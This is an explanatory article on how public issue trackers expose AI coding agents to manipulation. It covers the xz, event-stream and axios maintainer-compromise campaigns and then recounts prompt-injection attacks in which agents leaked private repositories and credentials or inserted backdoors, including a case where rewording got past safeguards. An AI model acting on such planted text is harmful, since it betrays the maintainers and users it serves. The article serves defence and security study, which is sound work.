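# Coding agents that take work from public issue trackers as a social engineering target

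## How does a coding agent take work from a public issue tracker?

Open-source projects mostly work in public, on platforms that keep a project's code next to the discussion about it. The largest is GitHub. A project there has a repository, which holds its code and the history of every change, and usually an issue tracker, a public list where people report bugs, request features and ask questions. Each entry is called an issue. A proposed change to the code is called a pull request, and it becomes part of the software when someone with permission merges it. People with permission to merge changes or publish releases are called maintainers.

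Until a few years ago, only people and simple scripts read issues. Now AI systems built on large language models read them too. Some of these systems, called coding agents, also edit the code, run tools such as the project's tests, and return a finished change. This saves maintainers a lot of dull work, but it also means that text from a stranger can direct software that has some of the maintainers' powers. How far a patient, dishonest stranger could exploit this depends on ordinary details of how a project gets from an issue to a release.

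### One bug report, from posting to release

Suppose a small library reads dates from text files. Someone who has never contributed to it finds that it crashes on 29 February and opens an issue with a title, a two-sentence description and the error message. Anyone with a GitHub account can do this without approval unless the maintainers have restricted who can open issues. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, which is based on an interview with a maintainer of the AutoGPT project, mentions that projects can limit new issues to collaborators or turn off pull requests, and that the database project SQLite takes bug reports but no outside code.

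A maintainer reads the report, finds it plausible and assigns the issue to Copilot, GitHub's own coding agent, as they would to a colleague. According to GitHub's documentation, the agent receives the issue's title, its description, the comments posted so far and any extra instructions the maintainer adds. It does not receive comments posted after the assignment. On a long thread, the agent therefore gets all the earlier comments, including any the maintainer only skimmed. Copilot also loads the repository's instruction files, which agents treat as standing guidance from the project. Other agents look for their own files, such as CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's Claude.

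According to GitHub's *Application card*, the agent can edit files and run tests in a temporary environment that lasts only for the session. A firewall, on by default, limits which outside addresses the agent can reach, and automatic scans look for vulnerabilities in the new code. The agent acts through a token, a credential that lets a program read or change a repository. Copilot's token gives it fairly narrow access. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, the agent can push changes only to its own branches (parallel versions of the code), never to the main one. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* adds that it has no access to other repositories.

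Copilot finds the leap-year mistake, fixes it, adds a test, opens a pull request and asks the maintainer who assigned the issue for a review. By default, the project's workflows (automated jobs that the platform runs in response to events) do not run until someone with write access approves them, because workflows can hold secrets. If the project's rules require an approving review, the person who asked Copilot for the work cannot give it.

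Until recently, a required approval had to come from a second person. In September 2026, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators can let Copilot's review agent give an approval that counts toward the required number. The option is off by default, administrators can limit it to certain file paths, and new commits cancel the approval. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's coding agent, and the approval announcement names no exception for these. If none applies, a project that turned on both features could merge a change that one AI agent wrote and another approved after only one person had looked at it. This fits poorly with GitHub's application card, in which the company warns that the review agent can miss problems, especially in large or complex changes,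 and asks for careful human review as well.

Finally, a maintainer merges the fix and, days or months later, publishes it in a release under the project's name. Everyone who updates the library receives the fix, but few users will see the issue it came from.

### Triage, review, workflow and coding agents

Some agents on a tracker don't write code. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) divide agents by role into four classes, which differ in what they read and how much damage a mistake can do.

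| Kind of agent | What it reads | What it can typically do |
|---|---|---|
| Triage agent | Newly filed issues | Label, sort and prioritize issues, and spot duplicates |
| Review agent | The changes in a pull request, with its title and description | Comment; in some projects approve or request changes |
| Workflow agent | Whatever set off the workflow, plus repository files | Run commands in the workflow's environment, which often contains tokens and secrets |
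| Coding agent | Issues, pull requests and repository files | Edit code, run tools, open or update pull requests |

One product can fill several of these roles. Anthropic's Claude Code Action, a component that projects add to their workflows, can label issues, review changes or write features depending on the prompt. The categories also overlap, since a triage agent usually runs inside a workflow. An agent's job therefore doesn't determine what its token permits. The standard installation that Anthropic documents requests permission to read and write code, issues and pull requests, so a project that only wants its bug reports labeled has to narrow those permissions itself.

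### What starts an agent

In the leap-day story a maintainer started the agent by hand, and most of the main products work this way by default. Assigning an issue to Copilot requires write access to the repository. OpenAI's Codex starts when someone types @codex in a comment on a pull request. If the comment asks for a review, Codex reviews the change, and it treats anything else as a task, according to OpenAI's documentation. The Claude action starts when someone types @claude in a comment on an issue or pull request. Anthropic's *Security* document states that only users with write access can trigger it. An option lets other people trigger it too, but the document calls this a significant risk and reserves it for workflows with very few permissions, such as issue labeling.

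In the other arrangement, no one has to start the agent. Claude Code can run with a preset prompt on any GitHub event, including a new issue. GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) introduced a similar feature for Copilot in June, called "automations". A user writes a prompt and chooses which tools the agent may use, and the agent then runs every time someone opens an issue. Since August, a comment containing a set phrase can also start an automation, as GitHub's *Trigger Copilot automations with comments* (2026) explains.

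Copilot automations also have cautious defaults. They ignore events from users without write access, and GitHub's *About Copilot automations* gives prompt injection as the reason. A documented repository setting lifts this restriction, but in mid-2026 automations ran only in private and internal repositories, which the general public can't access. According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, GitHub Agentic Workflows also limits execution by default to people with write permission or higher. The guide advises care with the setting that opens a public repository's workflow to everyone. Projects presumably do use such settings for triage, because a labeling agent that ignores strangers would miss many of the reports that need labels.

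A project can also combine the hand-started and automatic arrangements. GitHub's *Copilot Cloud Agent* describes a workflow that automatically assigns an existing issue to Copilot, provided the project supplies a separate personal token. In such a project, the first human to look at a report may be the one reviewing the resulting code.

The write-access rule keeps strangers from starting an agent, but the agent can still be given text they wrote. The maintainer who assigned the leap-day bug had every right to do so, and the agent still received a stranger's text. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that ranks content partly by author association, the platform's label for an account's relation to the project. At one of the stricter levels, an agent in a public repository sees issues only from owners, members and collaborators.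 This is safe, but it would block outside reports like the leap-day bug, and receiving those is most of the point of a public tracker.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

A language model works on one sequence of text. Before each step, the program around the model assembles that sequence from the vendor's standing instructions, the project's instruction files, the maintainer's request, the issue, its comments and any files the agent has opened. The model computes a likely next fragment from the whole sequence, adds it to the end and repeats. Some of the generated text explains things to the user, and some consists of commands that the program executes.

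Vendors use special markers to show where the operator's instructions end and outside material begins, and they train the model to give the operator's instructions more weight. But the markers are part of the same sequence as the text, and the weighting is a learned tendency whose reliability depends on the wording. By contrast, a programmer can send a database a command with blanks in it and send the user's values separately, so that the database never treats a value as a command. Nobody has found a comparable separation for language models that still lets them take work from an issue tracker.

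Part of the difficulty is that the agent's job requires it to act on a stranger's text. To fix the leap-day bug, it has to learn from the issue that the library should accept 29 February, and act on that. An agent that ignored every request in an issue would be safe but useless. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), on the security design of its agentic workflows, states that agents "must consume untrusted inputs". The agent should act on the parts of the text that describe the task and ignore the parts intended to make it work for someone else. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) notes that the leading models increasingly resist instructions planted in the body of an issue or pull request. This resistance makes a bad outcome less likely but does not rule it out.

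### Prompt injection, misleading requests and social engineering

Prompt injection is text meant to make an agent that reads it follow the writer's instructions instead of its operator's. It isn't always harmful. Nakibly and Babo came across a project that had placed a line in a pull request asking any automated agent to add robot emojis to the title, so that maintainers could spot machine-written contributions. A contributor who sent an agent to fix some code had not asked for emojis, so if they appeared, the agent had followed someone else's instructions. A person viewing the page would not see the line, but an agent reading the raw source would. Prompt injection is often hidden in this way, but it can also be in plain view.

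A misleading request looks like ordinary work, but carrying it out would make the software unsafe. Similarly, a visitor to an office building might file a repair ticket complaining that the door on the third-floor stairs is heavy and keeps swinging shut, and asking for it to be fixed so that it stays open. The door is a fire door, so a caretaker who does this makes the building less safe, even though handling repair tickets is the caretaker's job. The ticket hides nothing and contains no instruction to ignore the building manager. A tool that strips hidden text or looks for commands aimed at an AI would not flag a request like this.

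Social engineering is broader. It means getting someone to misuse their own authority by deceiving or pressuring them. A student who invents a sick cat to get a library fine waived is a small example. The librarian is allowed to waive fines, but does so because of a lie. The request itself is reasonable enough; the deceit is about the circumstances and the person asking. Social engineering can use misleading requests, flattery, urgency or months of apparent helpfulness. Whether or not an agent can be "deceived" in the full sense, an agent with a token has authority in practice, and other people can try to turn that authority to uses its owner would refuse.

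### A suggestion to a person, a specification to an agent

A human maintainer who reads the leap-day report can treat it as a suggestion. The maintainer may doubt it, ask for an example, decide that the behavior is intended, or leave it for a year. When the maintainer assigns the issue to an agent, the agent is told to resolve it, and the text of the report becomes something close to a specification because it defines what counts as finished. In a November 2025 post on security principles for its agents, GitHub raised the question of who issues the directive when Copilot is assigned to an issue, the person who filed it or the person who assigned it. Arguably, the maintainer authorizes a directive that the person who filed the issue mostly wrote.

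This is tolerable as long as the maintainer has thought about the content before assigning it, because that judgment turns the suggestion into an instruction. A maintainer who assigns twenty issues in a morning judges each one less carefully, and when an agent starts on every new issue, nobody judges them at all. Nakibly and Babo describe a small game bot that files players' feature requests as issues, which the bot's owner has a coding agent implement. One player's request included an extra change that benefited that player. They write that the request needed "only an agent that treats a user's request as a specification" to succeed.

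In an example from AutoGPT, the agents belonged to contributors rather than the project, and nobody was trying to mislead them. The maintainers announced that they would automatically close any pull request that did not follow the template. The agents complied before the rule took effect. Human contributors sometimes departed from the template, so Nicholas Tindle, the engineer interviewed, takes a badly filled-in one as a sign that a person submitted the pull request. The template also mentions testing in passing, which triggers a stored set of instructions, and agents that only had to complete a form end up launching the application and trying out the change. This is one project's experience, but it suggests how literally an agent may take text that a person would treat as paperwork.

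Agents can still ask questions about an issue, report that the request makes no sense, or refuse it. The maintainer can add instructions on when to do so.

### Adoption in late 2026

The best available count of automated agents comes from Isbarov and colleagues, who searched GitHub's public code in September 2026 for workflow files that call the main vendors' agents. They found about 30,300 for Claude Code Action, 2,200 for OpenAI's Codex and 1,600 for Google's Gemini CLI. They counted files, so a repository with three such workflows counts three times, and many of the files presumably keep the default setting, which lets only people with write access start the agent. But the search leaves out Copilot's coding agent, which a maintainer can assign from the issue page without a workflow file.

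The volume of text is much larger. Nakibly and Babo collected every public issue and pull request that people and programs created on GitHub from June to September 2026, about 95 million. The monthly figure rose from 18.9 million in June to 29.4 million in September, or close to a million a day. Agents wrote some of the additional text. When GitHub interviewed Tindle in May, AutoGPT had around 150 open pull requests, and agents had written a large part of them. Neither study measured how many of the 29.4 million items an agent read or acted on.

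## How did patient attackers win the trust of human maintainers?

Before AI agents could change repositories, an attacker who wanted harmful code in a popular project often had to get a person to let it in. A maintainer-compromise campaign is a sustained effort to gain a maintainer's trust, rights or credentials for that purpose. The best documented one ran from 2021 to 2024 and targeted xz, a compression library that one volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained since 2009. Much of it took place in public, on a mailing list and later on GitHub, so other people could reconstruct it almost message by message.

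### The xz campaign, stage by stage

Linux systems use xz to compress files. On several distributions, including Debian, Fedora and Ubuntu, the server program that handles remote logins also indirectly loaded part of xz, so someone who controlled xz could hope to break into a great many machines. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) gives dates for most of what follows.

The campaign began with useful work. On 29 October 2021, an account named Jia Tan sent the mailing list a harmless settings file for text editors, and a harmless fix followed a month later. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's changes, and did so reasonably well according to *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025). Collin merged the first of Jia Tan's commits (recorded changes to the code) in February 2022. Over the next two years Jia Tan contributed mostly documentation and translation, which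 take little effort and attract little scrutiny but keep an account visibly active. Przymus and Durieux suspect that the attacker used automatic translation, and they expect language models to make it easier to build a reputation this way. Only eight of Jia Tan's commits to xz were malicious.

The second stage relied on a tired volunteer and on what looked like demand from users. In late April 2022, someone calling themselves Jigar Kumar complained on the mailing list that one of Jia Tan's patches was making no progress. Collin had already accepted four of Tan's other patches. In May, another newcomer, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologized for being slow and wrote that Tan might take on a bigger role because his own resources were too limited. In June, Kumar claimed that Collin had lost interest. Collin replied that his "ability to care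 has been fairly limited", mostly because of long-term mental health issues, and that xz was an unpaid hobby project. Two weeks later, Ens expressed sympathy, advised him to know his limits and suggested that he hand part of the work to someone else.

Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, from the security company Kaspersky, reproduces six messages from Kumar and two from Ens, spread over about eight weeks. The pressure wasn't overwhelming, and it probably worked because the complaints were partly true. Patches did wait a long time, and Collin had said himself that something had to change. Jia Tan never had to ask for the job in these exchanges because other people did, and by 29 June Collin was describing Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already". Much of the help had reached Collin privately, which made it harder for anyone else to check, as helsleym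 (2024) pointed out in *A backdoor in xz*, a reader's comment on the news site LWN.

Collin then gave Jia Tan rights step by step. Jia Tan joined the project's organization on GitHub in October 2022 and began receiving its bug reports in November. On 30 December Jia Tan merged a batch of changes directly, so by then the account had commit access, the right to change the main code without asking. Cox dates the first release that Jia Tan built to 18 March 2023, while Przymus and Durieux put it in December 2022. Two days after the March release, Jia Tan arranged to receive the findings of a Google service that automatically looks for bugs in xz. In January 2024 Jia Tan also took over the website by moving it to GitHub. Any of these steps could have looked like help for a busy maintainer. In *Beneath the Mask*, Nealon (2025) counted 24 pull requests that Jia Tan merged without anyone else reviewing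 them. Collin, who posts as Larhzu, writes in a statement on the project's website that Jia Tan only had access to what was on GitHub, never to the main site or to the separate copy of the code there.

The harmful code went in on 23 February 2024, just under 28 months after the first patch. (Przymus and Durieux date the first backdoor commit a month earlier.) The code was a backdoor, a hidden way for the holder of a particular key to run commands on a machine without logging in. A compression library needs odd and damaged files for testing, which people can't read by eye and nobody reviews. Since long before Jia Tan's time, a note in the folder had explained that many of these files were made by hand. The attacker put most of the backdoor in two such files. Another part was only in the package that Jia Tan built for release the next day, so someone who read the public repository would not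 have found that part.

Most Linux users get a new release only when a distribution such as Debian or Fedora adopts it, so the backdoor would reach few people until that happened. Starting on 27 February, Jia Tan emailed a Fedora developer to get the new version included. On 25 March an account named Hans Jansen asked Debian to take the next version, which also contained the backdoor. The account had appeared once before, in June 2023, when it submitted a small speed improvement that the backdoor later used to attach itself. Two more unknown accounts supported the request, and one reported errors that the update would fix. Such errors were real, but the backdoor had caused them. Thorsten Glaser, a Debian contributor, objected to a change this large coming from someone other than the package's maintainer, and asked the maintainer, "Are you well?" One of the new accounts answered that the fix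 mattered more than a debate about policy. Debian adopted the new version on 27 March.

The campaign failed the next day. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who by his own account is not a security researcher, had noticed that remote logins on his test systems were using too much processor time. A rejected login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to xz, warned Debian and other distributions privately on 28 March, and published *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) on 29 March. By then the backdoor had reached pre-release versions of Fedora and Debian. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used it. Collin had to review almost three years of commits for other problems.

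### What is still unproven about xz

Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan. In *XZ Utils Backdoor*, the security writer Schneier (2024) thought that the sophistication of the operation pointed to a state. This is a reasonable guess, since few criminals would work for two years without income from the project, but it is based on how the attack was carried out, and the direct evidence of who did it is weak. In *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for* (2024), Alejandro Colomar found that 676 of 690 commits by Jia Tan recorded a time zone that includes China, the Philippines and part of Siberia, but anyone can change the clock on their own computer. Within days, Colomar also found a mistake in his analysis of the timestamps, after a script from Bachmeyer (2024), another participant in the discussion, led him to it.

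The evidence that the accounts pressuring Collin were fake is stronger, though also circumstantial. Cox thinks they were probably fake, because many of their email addresses never appeared elsewhere on the internet, even in leaked data, and were never used to write to the list again. Securelist adds that Jia Tan, Kumar and Ens made similar spelling and grammar mistakes and used similar kinds of addresses. Przymus and Durieux compared activity patterns across accounts and found no direct links, but they found that eight new people joined the mailing list while Jia Tan was gaining trust, compared with 29 who had been active before, and that six of the eight wrote only during that period. Some of the six may have been ordinary users with a question.

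Securelist leaves three explanations open. A small team may have run the whole campaign, or one person may have run it under several names. The third is that Jia Tan earned the position honestly, the complaints in 2022 were a coincidence, and other people manipulated Jia Tan in early 2024. The malicious commits came at hours when Jia Tan did not usually work, which could mean that someone else was using the account or that the attacker was in a hurry. The attacker had reason to hurry, because developers of another Linux component had been discussing a change that would have cut the connection between xz and the login server. Freund thought a hijacked account was less likely, since the committer had been discussing supposed fixes on several mailing lists for weeks. Anyone who favors the third explanation would also have to explain why Jansen returned in March 2024 with support from more unknown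 accounts. But if that explanation were true, no background check on Jia Tan in 2022 would have found anything.

Collin's account could settle some of this, at least about what happened in private. He has announced an article on how the backdoor got into the releases, but won't estimate when he will finish it.

### Similar approaches to other projects

In April 2024, about two weeks after the discovery, the heads of two foundations that support open-source projects reported something similar. In *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering*, Ginn and Arasaratnam describe a series of emails to the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts widely used JavaScript projects. The emails came under different names but had overlapping GitHub-associated addresses. Whoever sent the emails urged the foundation to update one of its popular projects to fix critical vulnerabilities,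 without specifying any, and asked to be made a maintainer despite having done little for the project. OpenJS did not give them access. Its team recognized a similar pattern in two JavaScript projects outside the foundation and alerted their leaders and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA.

The alert lists patterns for other maintainers to look out for:

- friendly but aggressive and persistent pursuit of a maintainer, or of the foundation or company behind the project, by people the community hardly knows
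- requests from new or unknown people to become maintainers
- endorsements from other unknown people, who may be the same person under false names
- pull requests that contain files no human can read
- source code that is deliberately obscure or hard to understand
- security problems that escalate gradually from a small start
- departures from the project's usual way of building and releasing software
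- false urgency, especially if it pushes a maintainer to shorten a review or skip a control

Most of these patterns come directly from the xz attack. The example of gradual escalation is the replacement of one function with a less safe version. According to Schneier's account, that change was made in 2021 to another project, libarchive, and no one noticed it at the time. Ginn and Arasaratnam also tell maintainers to pay attention to how an exchange makes them feel, because messages that create self-doubt or a sense of not doing enough may be part of an attack.

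The OpenJS emails were much cruder than the xz campaign. The senders asked for rights outright, without first spending a year fixing documentation. Because the foundation turned them down, no harmful code appeared, and the public evidence can't show whether they were attackers or pushy volunteers. Honest contributors can also show the warning signs. New people do offer help, good security fixes are sometimes urgent, and test files are often unreadable for honest reasons. Przymus and Durieux make the same point about Jia Tan, whose behavior looks suspicious in hindsight but closely resembled that of a skilled enthusiast. A maintainer who treats every such person as a suspect loses helpers that the project badly needs.

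### An earlier handover: event-stream in 2018

Years before xz, an attacker took over event-stream, a popular package, by offering to help. Event-stream helps JavaScript programs handle data that arrives piece by piece. It had well over a million downloads a week from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript code. Its creator, Dominic Tarr, had published more than 450 packages and no longer worked on this one.

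*A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022) traces the attacker's offer of help to the project's issue tracker. In July 2015, a user asked whether the project would welcome a new feature, and Tarr, the maintainer, replied that it would. Three years later, in August or early September 2018, an account named right9ctrl offered to help with maintenance and to add the feature. Tarr accepted and gave right9ctrl full publishing rights. Arvanitis and colleagues presume that the attacker had found the old issue. If so, the attacker was offering to do a task that Tarr had already approved in public.

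A few harmless commits followed. On 9 September right9ctrl added the feature by making event-stream depend on another small package, and on 5 October a new version of that package included harmful code. Projects that accepted minor updates automatically then received the code. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident*, the code did nothing in most places and was meant to steal from users of one Bitcoin wallet, Copay, who held more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. Developers found it because it used an outdated function, which triggered an unexpected warning in another tool in late October. npm removed the harmful package on 26 November.

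When people asked Tarr why he had handed event-stream to a stranger, he answered in his *statement on event-stream compromise* (2018) that a maintainer gets "literally nothing" from a popular package once maintaining it stops being fun. He had shared publishing rights before, as many people in the JavaScript community commonly did to thank and keep contributors, and right9ctrl seemed to him to be actually trying to help. Tarr was already glad to pass the job on, so the attacker didn't need a pressure campaign or two years of work. It took at most two months to get from the first offer to the harmful release.

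### Stolen credentials: axios in 2026

Collin and Tarr knowingly gave someone rights to their projects but were wrong about who it was. An attacker can also steal a maintainer's credentials, which is usually faster. The maintainer of axios, a JavaScript package for sending web requests, described such a theft in a public post-mortem. Solar Designer (2026) copied parts of it to a security mailing list in *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack*.

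About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as a company's founder contacted the maintainer, Jason Saayman. The attackers had copied the founder's likeness and the company's branding. They invited Saayman to a real workspace on the chat service Slack, which had channels with what looked like the company's LinkedIn posts, as well as profiles of its staff and of other open-source maintainers. Then they scheduled a video meeting, which several people seemed to attend. Saayman saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He assumed it was related to the meeting software and installed the missing item, which gave the attackers remote control of his machine and access to his npm credentials.

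Willison (2026), in *The Axios supply chain attack used individually targeted social engineering*, finds this easy to understand because he often has to install meeting software at the last moment and clicks "yes" as fast as he can to avoid being late.

The attackers published the first harmful version of axios at 00:21 UTC on 31 March 2026 and a second about forty minutes later. Users noticed almost at once and opened issues to warn others, but the attackers used Saayman's account to delete them. Another member of the project, DigitalBrainJS, told the community about the deletions and contacted npm, which removed both versions at 03:15. The attack took two weeks to prepare and lasted just under three hours, whereas the xz attacker spent more than two years preparing a backdoor that lasted five weeks.

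The Hacker News (2026) attributes the deception to UNC1069, a group that security companies link to North Korea. In the passages Solar Designer copied, Saayman writes only that the method mimics one Google had documented for that group. Datadog, a monitoring company, judges with "reasonable confidence" that the attack was unrelated to another campaign that month, which hit the security scanner Trivy and the AI library LiteLLM, among others.

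Credential theft can also spread by itself. VentureBeat reports that the Shai-Hulud worm of September 2025 started from one maintainer's phished account and copied itself into more than 500 packages, collecting more credentials on the way. GitHub, which owns npm, responded by overhauling the registry's login system, but according to VentureBeat, the axios attackers still got in half a year later with a long-lived stolen token. Better login security is meant to stop this kind of attack, but it would not have helped Collin or Tarr, because Jia Tan and right9ctrl used their own accounts and had permission.

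### The weaknesses these campaigns used

| Weakness | Where attackers used it |
|---|---|
| Exhaustion or lost interest | Collin was unwell and unpaid; Tarr no longer used his package |
| Gratitude for useful work | Jia Tan's patches and reviews; right9ctrl's offer to add a feature |
| A custom of rewarding helpers with rights | Jia Tan's gradual promotion; right9ctrl's immediate one |
| Guilt about letting users down | The complaints to Collin in 2022 |
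| Belief in apparent agreement | New accounts that backed each other on the xz and Debian lists; the fake colleagues in the axios case |
| Trust in familiar surroundings | The branded workspace and video meeting that deceived Saayman |
| Material that nobody reads | Test files in xz; in event-stream, a data file posing as test material |
| Hurry | The push to update Debian; the software prompt in the axios meeting |

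Several of these weaknesses are hardly faults. Open-source projects depend on gratitude and on giving rights to people who do good work, and Tarr argued that this custom had served everyone well until packages became worth attacking. The weaknesses also reinforce each other. Collin's exhaustion made Jia Tan's help more valuable, and the complaints gave Collin a reason to feel he owed users a quick solution. Saayman's case involved less of this. He only had to believe for a few minutes that a meeting was real, and didn't have to be tired or grateful or approve any code.

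### Cases that nobody caught

Both long-running deceptions were discovered through side effects. Freund found the xz backdoor while investigating slow logins, and developers found the harmful code in event-stream while investigating a stray warning. No reviewer spotted the code before release in either case. A somewhat more careful programmer could have avoided both clues, which suggests that these cases are known partly because the attackers made mistakes. Schneier believes that operations like xz have succeeded before, though he has no example. Failed attempts are just as hard to count, since a maintainer who ignores a pushy stranger rarely reports it.

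Nealon made one of the few attempts to look for undiscovered cases. He collected the public history of xz and 19 similar projects and searched for people who had merged their own pull requests without review. Of the 1,996 people who had written a pull request, 40 had done this. Four of the 40, Jia Tan and three others, were fairly recent arrivals who had gained this ability within two years. None of the other three was malicious. One had become the main maintainer after meeting the previous maintainer in person, another had contributed for years before the project moved to GitHub, and the third appeared to work for the same company as the project's maintainer.

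This is mildly reassuring about those 19 projects, but Nealon built the search around what people already knew about Jia Tan. It would miss an attacker who stole an account or always let someone else do the merging. Jia Tan's rise also wasn't the fastest of the four. Jia Tan took ten months to go from a first commit to merging unreviewed work, while the new principal maintainer, who was genuine, had taken two.

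## What attacks on tracker-reading agents have been shown or attempted?

In most published attacks on agents, the attacker posts a single issue or comment and waits for an agent to read it, without contributing anything first. These attacks are shorter than the one on Tarr, who gave away his package after one friendly offer, and the one on xz, where Jia Tan spent more than a year earning the right to make changes. Security researchers have demonstrated such attacks against the main vendors' agents since 2025. Real attempts are harder to find, but at least one led to an unauthorized release, and Nakibly and Babo published the first large count of real attempts in November 2026.

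### Demonstrations against the main vendors' agents

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, gave an early demonstration of an attack on people who connect a chat assistant to their GitHub account through MCP, a protocol that gives AI models access to outside tools. The attacker only needed to be able to open an issue on one of the user's public repositories. The researchers set up a public repository and several private ones, then posted a malicious issue on the public one. Acting as the owner, they asked Claude 4 Opus, a very recent model at the time, to look at the open issues. Claude read the private repositories and put what it found, including the owner's salary and plans to move to South America, into a public pull request.

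By default the assistant asks the user to confirm each tool use, but Invariant Labs notes that many people switch this off. The company also argued that GitHub could not fix the problem with server-side patches, because the server worked as intended. The problem was that one agent could read a stranger's text and private data in the same session. Invariant sells tools for controlling agents, so it stood to gain from this conclusion, but the later cases mostly support the argument.

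In August 2025, another security company, Trail of Bits, tested GitHub's Copilot, an agent that writes code. *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* describes the attack, which used a small web application that the researchers had written for the purpose. They opened an issue that asked for Spanish and French translations and contained hidden text. Once the maintainer assigned the issue to Copilot, it added the translations and a backdoor. The backdoor was in a machine-generated file that programmers rarely read, much as the xz attacker had used test files. GitHub already removed one common kind of hidden text before Copilot received an issue, but the researchers found another that got through. Copilot's firewall did not stop the attack either.

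Trail of Bits mentions no response from GitHub. The researchers also played the maintainer, so their test showed what Copilot would write but not whether a real reviewer would have merged it. They kept the issue and pull request online so readers could check whether they would have noticed anything suspicious.

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan, with help from two researchers at Johns Hopkins University, disclosed a similar attack on three vendors' agents and named it "Comment and Control". According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, the targets were Anthropic's security review agent, Google's Gemini CLI Action and Copilot. An attacker who could write a pull request title, an issue or a comment could get the agents to reveal credentials. Anthropic's and Google's agents started automatically, without any action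 from the targeted project, while Copilot again needed a maintainer to assign it the issue.

All three companies confirmed the findings and paid Guan's team rewards of $100 (Anthropic), $500 (GitHub) and $1,337 (Google). Anthropic had rated the problem critical, but its fix only blocked one tool that the attack had used. Google only added warnings to the model's standing instructions. GitHub called the problem a known architectural limitation. Guan told SecurityWeek that the method still worked in principle against Anthropic's agent, although he had not tried a complete attack after the fix. He thinks the malicious text is hard to exclude because it is "context that the agent is designed to process".

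In June, Microsoft (2026) reported that its threat researchers had found that Anthropic's Claude Code action could expose a workflow's secrets when it processed untrusted text such as an issue body. In July, Levi's *GitLost* described a leak from GitHub Agentic Workflows that a team at Noma Security had found. The team's workflow started when someone assigned an issue, and its agent could post comments and read the organization's other repositories, including private ones. The team opened an issue on a public repository that looked like a routine request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. An automation assigned the issue, and the agent posted the contents of a file from a private repository as a public comment.

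GitHub had built safeguards against this kind of attack, but the team got past them by trying different wordings until the model complied. The write-access rule didn't stop the attack either, presumably because the automation that assigned the issue, not the outsider who wrote it, started the agent. Levi's demonstration is the one most like the deceptions used on human maintainers, because the issue relied on a believable sender and request.

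In most of these cases, the researchers attacked repositories they had set up themselves. But at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the company Novee presented flaws in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex that it had found in the vendors' own repositories, running with default settings. Underhill (2026) reports in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* that a single issue from an untrusted account was enough for an attack. This is stronger evidence of exposure than a purpose-built test, because nobody had arranged the configuration to make the attack work and the vendors ought to know their products best. According to SC Media, the Claude Code flaw could have let an attacker run code, obtain tokens and change the repository. The Gemini CLI flaw scored 10, the maximum on the standard severity scale.

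Researchers publish the attacks that work, so these reports can't show how often agents resisted. In the attacks they describe, the model's own resistance was often the only safeguard against a stranger using text to obtain a valuable secret.

### The Cline release of February 2026

Cline is a widely used AI coding agent. According to its makers' *Postmortem* (2026), they added a workflow on 21 December 2025 that had Anthropic's Claude analyze and sort every new issue on their own tracker. They let people without write access start Claude and allowed it to run commands.

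The triage agent's token only let it read the code and edit issues. But the triage workflow shared a store of temporary files with the workflow that built Cline's nightly releases, and the release workflow held the tokens for publishing. Someone who misled the agent could therefore tamper with those files and, through them, reach the publishing tokens.

The security researcher Adnan Khan found this and reported it privately on 1 January 2026. Nobody at Cline dealt with the report until Khan made it public on 9 February. The team removed the workflow within half an hour and began to replace its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. When the team checked, npm's page for the organization showed no active tokens. On 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program.

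That version was the same as the previous one, except that it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. About eight hours later, Cline published a corrected version and revoked the token. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the incident affected only people who installed the command-line program from npm during those hours. The VS Code extension, which Cline says has 11 million users, was not compromised.

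Someone certainly used the exposed token. They probably obtained it by misleading the triage agent, though the public evidence for this step is thinner. Human failures also played a large part, since Cline could have prevented the release by answering Khan's report in January or by deleting the token correctly in February. Cline calls the added software, OpenClaw, benign, but the attacker could have added a backdoor instead. For about seven weeks, anyone with a GitHub account may have been able to publish a harmful version of Cline by opening one issue, whereas Jia Tan worked for more than two years to publish a harmful version of xz.

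### A campaign against workflow scripts

A stranger's text can also take over a workflow that uses no AI model. Some workflow scripts copy part of an issue or pull request into a command, and if that part contains code, the computer runs it. Unlike prompt injection, this can be fully prevented by keeping data separate from commands, as databases do, but many projects haven't done so.

Between 27 February and 2 March 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw searched open-source projects for similar weaknesses. Datadog counted 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments from the account across nine repositories. The account claimed to be an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. If this was true, an AI model was looking for flaws in ordinary automation. That March, Openwall (2026) distributed an alert on a security mailing list advising maintainers to scan their workflow files for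 unsafe patterns and replace any secrets that might have leaked. The alert also mentioned checks of author association, which are useful whether a script or an agent reads the text.

Attacks on scripts are not evidence that agents are easily manipulated, but they are easy to confuse with attacks on agents because both start with odd text on a public tracker and can end with a stolen token. Nakibly and Babo found 30 attempted attacks on scripts and excluded them from their count of attacks on agents.

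### Counting the hidden text on GitHub

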